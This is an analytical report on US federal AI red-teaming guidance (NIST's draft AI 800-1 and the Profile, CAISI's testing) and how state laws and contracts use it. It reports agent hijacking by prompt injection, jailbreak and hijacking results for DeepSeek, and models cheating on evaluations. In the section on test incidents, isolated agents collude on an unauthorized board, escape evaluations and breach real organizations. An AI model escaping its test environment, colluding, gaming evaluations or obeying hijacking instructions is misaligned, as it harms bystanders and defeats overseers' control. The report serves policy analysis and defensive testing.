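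Restrictions on publishing are a weaker explanation. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its assessments of particular models in June 2026, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing research. But the center did publish advice in October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Findings about particular companies' systems seem harder to release than general advice, which is what a final version of AI 800-1 would be. The unpublished report on the CAMLIS exercise would fit that pattern.

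Anyone who wants to finish the draft may soon need White House support. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could give the draft a powerful sponsor, or leave even fewer people at NIST to work on it.

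### A second new name

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for a system far better than people at every mental task, but the order applies it to all AI.

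NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on commercial systems. That role would not prevent the center from finishing advice to developers.

The change of vocabulary could make the two documents harder to track, since both have "AI" in their numbers. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a renamed topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. But on 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on machine learning as an "SI Report" numbered SP 2400-102. If NIST treats its older guidance the same way, the final version of AI 800-1 may have a different title and number, and anyone searching for the old ones could miss it.

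### Was the first renaming a narrowing or a retreat?

Lutnick presented the change from AISI to CAISI as a correction. He wrote that censorship and regulation had long been used under "the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his view, the government should focus on demonstrable risks and leave companies free to compete.

Lutnick's claim about limits doesn't describe AISI's guidance well, because the misuse-risk draft was voluntary. His case is stronger if he meant the draft's indirect effects, since the trade association SIIA had warned that lawmakers were starting to turn NIST's suggestions into legal duties. But that concern is a reason to word guidance carefully, or to ask lawmakers not to make it mandatory, and it applies equally to any standards CAISI writes.

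Investing News Network took the other view, that the administration had stripped "safety" from the institute's title and mission. It described a "sharp departure" from the Biden administration's effort to reduce AI's risks through safety standards, toward a focus on competitiveness and foreign threats. Broadband Breakfast also described a turn toward national security and deregulation. Both news outlets were writing within a week of the announcement, before anyone could know what CAISI would do.

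CAISI's later work supports part of each view. In July 2026, two people familiar with its role told Transformer that it was still testing and studying the most advanced models, as it had since the Biden administration. Broader work also continued elsewhere in NIST. The March 2026 slides include the ARIA program, and measuring trustworthiness was still one of the Information Technology Laboratory's aims. If the government had abandoned everything except weapons and hacking, it would probably have ended that work and withdrawn the Profile.

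The misuse-risk draft is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's account. If the purpose was to narrow the institute's work to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the institute should have finished its nearly complete guide to testing for those risks among the first things it did. The instruction to revise the AI RMF also goes beyond narrowing one office's mission, because it changes advice that another part of NIST wrote for hospitals, banks and anyone else who uses AI.

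NIST more likely neglected the draft than decided to kill it, since it left the text online and never announced that it had given up. Transformer described CAISI in 2026 as "sidelined" and pointed out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to the center. Developers can still use the January 2025 text, but NIST hasn't updated its advice on cyberattacks or biological weapons for the much more capable models they now have to test.

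## What does CAISI now do and advise on red teaming?

Since CAISI took over from AISI in June 2025, it has written mostly about measuring what models can do, and little of that advice concerns red teaming. It has also tested models itself and helped analyze attacks on them, but in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. Most of this work appeared before the center became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026.

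### Newer guidance

| Document or program | Subject | Nearest part of the misuse-risk draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft, comments until 31 March 2026) | Automated benchmark evaluations of language models | The cheap first tests in Practice 4.1 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for analyzing test results | The advice on immature measurements in Practice 4.1 |
| AI 800-4 | Practices and challenges after deployment, drawn from workshops and published research | Monitoring under Objective 6 |
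| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Agents that work securely for their users and with other systems | None |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft, August 2026) | Building a custom evaluation | The menu of test types in Appendix C |

None of these is mainly about red teaming. A developer who wants to know who should be on a red team, what goal to set, or how long to give the testers still has to use the January 2025 draft.

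AI 800-2 develops one part of that draft. In an automated benchmark, a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. This continues work on reproducibility that Stanford HAI asked for in 2024. But unlike a human attacker, a benchmark with fixed tasks can't adapt when a model refuses.

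A single score can also hide how an agent fails. An agent that books nine flights correctly and empties the customer's bank account on the tenth attempt would score 90%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave CAISI findings on agent reliability that the researchers considered directly relevant to the draft.

AI 800-3 is useful to red teams. CAISI wrote it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to NIST's *New Report*. ExecutiveGov reports that it highlights generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods if the evaluator specifies them correctly. These models can account for related results, such as answers to similar questions.

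Red-team results are often related to one another too. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 3,000 harmful prompts, made by varying ten templates. 300 prompts succeed, all from the same template. If the developer treats every prompt as independent, the success rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 11%. But for estimating how often a new template would work, the developer has only ten results, one of them a success, and the interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. Relying on the first interval would make the developer far too confident about attacks it hasn't tried.

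The August draft comes from NIST more generally, not CAISI specifically. ANSI (2026), the US standards body, says the draft describes a four-stage method for assessing language models and agents through several "events". Red teaming could presumably be one of these events.

### Testing whether agents can be hijacked

CAISI has paid particular attention to agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or a code repository that an agent reads while working for a user. In January 2025, AISI published work on improving tests for hijacking and stressed that the tests have to keep changing, because real attackers look for new methods and adapt them to each target.

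This work is closer to the Profile than to the misuse-risk draft. The Profile's action MS-2.7-007 already covered prompt injection, though not specifically for agents. In the typical case under the draft's Practice 4.2, the attacker is a user who wants the model's help with something harmful, whereas the user is usually the victim of a hijacking.

About a year later, CAISI reported on a much larger exercise in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to try to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

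That last result is less informative than it sounds. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and an attack that worked on average only once in 5,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST also reports sharp differences between models, which are more useful to a company choosing an agent. More capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack, so a company can't substitute a high score in coding or mathematics for a security test.

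The researchers also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked against the more robust models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones, but the reverse didn't hold. A developer who tests a new model with old attacks should therefore check which models those attacks had defeated. Resisting attacks that defeated only weak models is poor evidence of security, just as failing a hard proxy task is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than failing an easy one.

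CAISI helped design the analysis and was to receive the competition's data, including the attackers' strategies, for use in its own tests. The public learned which kinds of weakness the models shared, and the working attacks went to people who could use them to improve defenses. Dividing the results this way is sensible and in line with the misuse-risk draft.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 because the White House's AI Action Plan had directed it to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

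Two of the results concern adversarial testing:

- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment.

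The first gap is too large for small grading errors to explain. But developers could have prepared their models for a common technique, and the testers didn't have the time to adapt that Practice 4.2 would have given them. The 8% therefore probably underestimates what a skilled attacker could achieve against the American models. The figure also counts any response to a malicious request, even though the response may be useless.

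The hijacking result is hard to apply without the underlying rates, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% versus 1% or 60% versus 5%. A company might accept an agent that fails once in a hundred attacks but reject one that fails once in twenty.

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Under Practice 4.2, the testers would consider attacks that use the weights. A test that relies on prompts may greatly understate what a skilled attacker could do with an open model.

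CAISI was independent of the developers it tested, which is one of the draft's four factors for choosing testers, but another is having no incentives that conflict with the test's goal. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". An agency with a duty to promote American AI has some reason to find a Chinese rival weak, even if its staff do honest work.

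CAISI's language was more careful than Lutnick's. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the center as saying that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model didn't imply it was better than another. The best protection against bias is to publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests, as the draft recommends for capability evaluations. CAISI evaluated a later open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST.

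### Tests of American models before release

CAISI has published less about its tests of unreleased American models. These tests probably come closest to what the draft recommends. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration, when AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies before deployment. The Action Plan also directed CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers.

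On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. These terms help with two problems that the draft describes: refusals that hide a model's abilities and a shortage of weapons experts.

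The announcement of the 40 evaluations omits how many included red teaming against safeguards, how long testers had, and what they found. The table compares what CAISI disclosed about its three main kinds of exercise with four terms from the draft.

| | Hijacking competition | DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make an agent take a harmful action | Compare Chinese and American models, including their resistance to attack | Assess capabilities and risks relevant to national security |
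| Resources | Over 400 members of the public | CAISI's experts, public and private benchmarks | CAISI and experts from other agencies |
| Access | Agents in realistic tasks | For hijacking, agents in a simulated environment | Often models with reduced or no safeguards |
| Publication | Research paper and public summary | Public report | A count of evaluations and a general description |

In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also told it to remove the announcement of the three agreements. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

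Practice 7.1 would justify keeping dangerous details secret, but a complete halt also withholds harmless information, such as how many hours the testers had and whether the developer fixed what they found.

Transformer checked the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies described several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies chose not to mention or couldn't disclose. But without published findings, the public can't judge that quality.

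CAISI's results also seem to have had little effect on the government's own decisions. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence. Under Objective 5 of the draft, companies should use test results to inform deployment decisions, and the government would set a better example by following this advice itself.

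### Who tests under the June 2026 order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave other agencies the main role in testing for cyberattacks. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Treasury and the departments responsible for defense and homeland security design the arrangement in consultation with NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The agencies also develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the arrangement covers, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

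A capability benchmark can't show whether a model's safeguards work. The agencies could also red-team the safeguards during the 30 days, but they could learn only so much in that time, and some of the attackers that the NSA worries about have far more than a month. Ten full-time testers could make about 43 attempts of 40 hours each. If all 43 failed, and the attempts were treated as independent, the agencies could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 7%.

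CAISI still has some part in testing. CNA reported in October that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. It may do much of the technical work even if another agency makes the decision. But without published results, developers can no longer copy its methods, and being able to do so was one of the more practical benefits of having a standards agency run the tests.

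### When agents reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

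According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered the likely role of agents from its own test on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

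These incidents exposed a gap in the misuse-risk draft. Practices 4.1 and 4.2 contain no recommendation on how to isolate a model, how to check that the isolation works, or who should stop a test that goes wrong. Under Objective 4, NIST does tell developers to measure risk while "avoiding harm from measuring dangerous activities", and the draft's appendix on cyberattacks describes tests in "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts".

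The draft advises giving a model tools such as a web browser, getting its best performance and testing it without safeguards. These steps make the results more informative, but they also make an escape more likely or more harmful. NIST does mention agents with an internet connection in its advice on cyber evaluations, but the concern there is that an agent might look up the answers.

The omission arises because the draft covers only deliberate misuse of a model, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the draft doesn't cover that harm, even though it covers the model and the skill being tested. Objective 3 addresses threats to the model from outsiders and dishonest employees, but not threats from the model. The Institute for Security and Technology asked for the model itself to be considered a possible insider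 threat, and granting that request would have begun to address the omission.

NIST could fill much of the gap with methods it already recommends for other purposes. The cybersecurity red teams in Practice 3.1 could also check whether an agent could escape a test environment. A developer could run this check before adding the model, then list the systems the agent may access, monitor its traffic during the test, and give somebody the authority to shut it down. The record of each red-team exercise could also describe the environment, which the documentation for Practice 4.2 doesn't specifically include.

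Stricter isolation can lead a developer to underestimate risk, because an agent with no internet connection may fail at a task it could do in the real world. A realistic simulation reduces this problem, and CAISI used one to test DeepSeek's agents. But large networks are difficult to simulate convincingly, and according to the January 2025 draft, few benchmarks simulated whole networks. For the most capable models, a somewhat less realistic test is still better than one that harms a bystander.

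In December 2025, before the incidents, CAISI published an account of how models cheat on tests of agents and described using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. METR's finding about the scoring system suggests that cheating and escaping can be connected, because an agent that looks for a shortcut may look outside the test. Evaluators who read only the final score would miss both. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that evaluators have to examine every step an agent took, and that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

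The incidents increased political interest in CAISI. At a House hearing in July, Representative Jay Obernolte said the attack on Hugging Face "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He thought the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, ten times its budget.

The Associated Press reported that CAISI kept a low profile on safety testing while companies disclosed attacks involving their models. The most relevant advice was the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA on incidents during AI training. OpenAI's September incident happened during training and the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation, but many of the same controls would probably help in both.

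### The September accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported that day in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Without running a red team itself, an auditor could check whether a company followed its own red-teaming plan, repeated a test after changing a safeguard, and kept its agents inside the test environment.

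By 8 November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role remained for government testers if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside firms. One answer is that CAISI doesn't depend on the companies for income and can use classified information about attackers. Its agreements are voluntary, though, so companies can refuse to work with it, just as they can limit an outside firm's access or stop using it.

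The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are an exception, but the public doesn't benefit from them while the results stay secret. Letting CAISI publish summaries again would address part of the complaint without a new institution.

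## Does any law or contract give the guidance force?

Neither NIST document binds anyone by itself, but laws and contracts can give voluntary guidance legal weight. Lawmakers can make it part of a defense in court, or require companies to explain which standards they use. A buyer can also write it into a contract. Texas lawmakers have made the Profile part of a narrow defense. None of the state laws below mentions AI 800-1.

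| Law | Reference to NIST | Role of red teaming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Names the Profile | Finding a violation this way is a defense | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Names the AI RMF | Part of a defense, along with fixing the violation and following a framework | Repealed from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | None | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
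| California SB 53 | None, but mentions "national standards" | Not named, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### The Texas defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) bans several uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves and intentional unlawful discrimination. The state attorney general can sue under the act, but individuals can't. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

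The defense is in section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code Chapter 552* (2025). A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant "discovers a violation" through any of the following:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including "adversarial testing or red-team testing"
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile or follows another recognized risk management framework to the same degree

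Following the Profile is therefore not a defense by itself. It helps only a company that found the violation through internal review. A company that found the violation by red teaming can use the defense without having followed the Profile.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, and an engineer secretly instructs it to reject anyone over 60. If the firm's red team notices the pattern by submitting applications that differ only in age, the firm can rely on the testing defense. If a manager finds the instruction while reviewing the engineer's files, the firm would also have to show that it substantially complied with the Profile or a similar framework.

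The example has to involve a rogue engineer because most of the Texas bans depend on intent. A red team is more likely to find a chatbot that unintentionally treats older applicants worse. Under the act, a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) isn't enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate, so the firm may not have violated the act. A company that did intend the harm would find it hard to argue that it had "discovered" the harm. So the testing defense will probably matter less often than its wording suggests.

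Some duties don't depend on intent. For example, a health care provider must tell patients when it uses AI in their treatment. If a hospital forgot to add this notice to its chatbot, an internal review would be more likely to find the mistake than a red team trying to make the chatbot give wrong drug doses. The hospital would then have a reason to show that it followed the Profile.

The act doesn't define red-team testing or set a minimum standard for it, so an afternoon of prompting by two employees might qualify if it turned up the violation. The testing defense applies only when the testing finds the violation, so a company that paid for six months of expert red teaming and missed it couldn't use the defense. The company could still cite the work as evidence of reasonable care, which the act presumes until the attorney general shows otherwise.

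The defense also doesn't explicitly require the company to fix what it found. Read literally, it would protect a firm whose red team reported the biased chatbot in March and whose managers left it running until the attorney general sued in December. A court might resist that reading because the 60-day period is meant to get violations fixed, so a company would be unwise to rely on it.

### What would "substantially complies" mean?

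The act doesn't define this phrase either, and the Profile is awkward to comply with because its suggested actions are optional and unranked.

Suppose one company carries out 150 of the Profile's roughly 200 actions but skips all thirteen that mention red teaming or adversarial testing. Another carries out only 60, chosen because they address its product's main risks, and records why it left out the rest. The second company came closer to using the Profile as NIST intended, even though the first complied more fully by a simple count.

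A court should prefer the second company's approach, because counting actions would reward easy paperwork over difficult tests. But the court would also have to ask whether the company's choice of actions was reasonable for the product. Otherwise, a careless company could choose six easy actions and claim full compliance.

A defendant relying on internal review would probably need to show:

- which version of the Profile was current, and that the company was using it
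- which actions it chose, and why it considered the others unnecessary
- records proving that it carried out the chosen actions
- how its review process found the violation, and when

The Profile offers little help with the third item, but a company could use the documentation list for Practice 4.2 in the misuse-risk draft. The records could also be useful earlier in a case, because the attorney general may ask for a system's performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards, along with other relevant documents, when investigating a complaint.

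The act created a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council but barred it from issuing binding guidance. Companies may therefore have to wait for a court to clarify the standard, or infer it from the cases the attorney general brings.

### What happens if NIST revises the Profile?

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance, so NIST can change the terms of a legal defense under state law without another vote by Texas lawmakers. This keeps the law current but makes it harder for companies to plan.

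The act has no grace period, so a company that had followed the 2024 text for two years could be out of date as soon as NIST published a new Profile. The act also doesn't specify whether the relevant version is the one that was current when the violation began, when the company discovered it, or when the attorney general sued. The date of discovery seems the most natural choice, because the defense depends on how the company discovered the violation.

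A company still following the old Profile after NIST revised it could claim substantial compliance with the new text if little had changed. It could also argue that the old Profile still counted as "another" recognized framework, but a court might doubt that lawmakers who asked for the latest version meant to accept an earlier one.

If NIST removed the Profile's advice on bias, a company could stop testing for bias and still qualify for the defense. NIST might also change the document's title, now that federal agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The act quotes the current title, but a court would probably accept a clear successor. If NIST withdrew the Profile without replacing it, the 2024 text would arguably remain the most recent version.

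The planned revision of the AI RMF wouldn't by itself change the Texas act's reference to the Profile, because the act doesn't name the framework behind it. Federal action against state AI laws could have a larger effect. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, he wrote that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct agencies to make sure Texas didn't lose federal funding. If Texas stopped enforcing the act, companies wouldn't need the defense.

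### Colorado's stricter defense, and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's earlier *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained a more demanding defense. The bill dealt with discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending. To use this defense, a company had to prove that it had discovered a violation, for example through red teaming, and cured it. It also had to prove that it complied with the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with a suitable alternative.

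Under that text, the recruitment firm could have used a red team's report in its defense only if it had also fixed its chatbot and shown that it managed AI risks properly in general. This gives companies better incentives than the Texas wording, because a firm gets no defense if it finds a problem and leaves it unfixed.

The defense in the Colorado law covered red teaming as the term was "defined or used by" NIST, but NIST's two documents use the term differently. A defendant in a discrimination case would naturally have cited the Profile, because its broader meaning of the term includes searching for biased answers.

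Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had agreed not to enforce the old law over the summer, after a federal lawsuit against it. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

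The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor red teaming. If a company breaks the law and the attorney general thinks the violation can be fixed, the company will usually have 60 days to fix it, no matter how the violation was discovered. The attorney general doesn't have to give that time to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law also drops the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk-management program. Companies have lost a reason to follow the AI RMF, but they also have fewer duties they could be accused of breaching.

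Red-team findings could still matter in Colorado, where developers must tell the businesses that use their decision-making systems about "known limitations", including known risks. If a red team shows that a hiring tool marks down older applicants, the developer can hardly claim not to know. Unfortunately, this gives developers who would rather disclose nothing a reason not to test.

### California's duty to publish a framework

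California's SB 53 requires disclosure, mainly from "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes as companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

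The section doesn't name NIST. A developer could reasonably call the Profile a national standard or a best practice, since a federal agency published it after public consultation. A critic could answer that a set of optional suggestions isn't a standard. Either way, the developer only has to describe its approach. The Governor of California (2025) summarized the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" such standards, which sounds slightly stronger than the statute. A developer might be able to comply with the statute by explaining that it considered NIST's advice and adopted little of it.

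The duty becomes stronger once the developer makes a specific promise, because it must also "implement" and "comply with" its own framework. If a developer writes that an outside red team will attack the model under Practice 4.2 before every major release, and then makes such a release without that test, it has broken a California law, even though NIST's draft is voluntary. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

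A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to promise less. A promise to "take account of NIST guidance" is much harder to break than a promise that "thirty testers will each have 40 hours". The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Other parts of the law require developers to disclose more about their testing than a reference to NIST would show. A developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five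 years. NIST recommends similar reports in Practice 7.1 but can't require anyone to publish them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further than SB 53 by letting agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. Companies would then no longer benefit from keeping their promises vague. NIST's current documents would need substantial rewriting to serve as those standards, because neither sets a pass mark.

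### Why the unfinished draft is harder to rely on

Texas lawmakers named the Profile but not AI 800-1, so a company relying on AI 800-1 would have to argue that the draft is "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. NIST's authorship helps that argument, but an opponent could point out that NIST has never finalized the draft.

The Texas act also gives developers little reason to red-team their safeguards against misuse. Under a separate part of section 552.105(e), a defendant isn't liable if another person uses its system in a way the act prohibits. If a customer used a chatbot in a prohibited way, the developer could rely on that provision whether or not it had red-teamed the chatbot's safeguards.

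A judge could compare a company's red-teaming records with the draft's documentation list for Practice 4.2. The Profile has legal recognition but no such list, so in this respect the draft would be more useful to a court.

### Writing the guidance into a contract

A contract can make any document binding on the parties, even an unfinished draft. The contract should cite the exact version, such as "NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025", because "NIST's guidance on misuse" may refer to a different text in five years.

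A clause requiring a supplier to "comply with NIST AI 600-1" would be easy to write and hard to enforce, because the supplier could choose a few convenient actions and claim to have complied. A hospital buying a chatbot would do better to select the actions itself and add the details that NIST leaves out:

| NIST's suggestion | What the hospital's contract could add |
|---|---|
| Red-team for prompt injection and other attacks (MS-2.7-007) | Before each new model version, with at least 100 hours of testing |
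| Red-team for leaks of personal data (MS-2.10-001) | By testers who didn't build the system |
| Document the instructions given to red teamers (MS-2.8-002) | A copy for the hospital, with the team's expertise, access, time and results |
| Follow up with a timeline for fixing incidents (MG-2.4-003) | 30 days for serious flaws, including those found before launch, with a right to withhold payment |

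The numbers are invented, but any buyer with enough bargaining power could set its own. A government agency could use similar terms when it buys AI. A small clinic probably couldn't persuade a large developer to accept them, and might have to settle for a summary of tests the developer had already run.

Contracts also protect fewer people than statutes do. If the supplier skipped the tests, the hospital could withhold payment, but a patient given the wrong drug dose generally couldn't sue for breach of a contract they weren't party to. The patient's lawyer might still cite the Profile in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

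### What a developer's citation of NIST is worth

A developer can mention either document in its safety framework or in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Such a citation isn't evidence of compliance, since NIST doesn't certify companies or check their claims. How much it tells an outsider depends on the wording, as these invented statements illustrate:

| Statement | What an outsider could check |
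|---|---|
| "Our red teaming is informed by NIST guidance." | Almost nothing |
| "Our red teaming aligns with NIST AI 600-1." | Little, unless the developer lists the actions it chose |
| "We follow Practice 4.2 of the January 2025 draft." | Whether published details of the team, goal, access and time match the recommendations |
| "Twenty outside testers spent 40 hours each attacking the release version, and three reached the goal." | The claim itself, if an auditor can see the records |

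The last statement is the most informative, even though it doesn't mention NIST.
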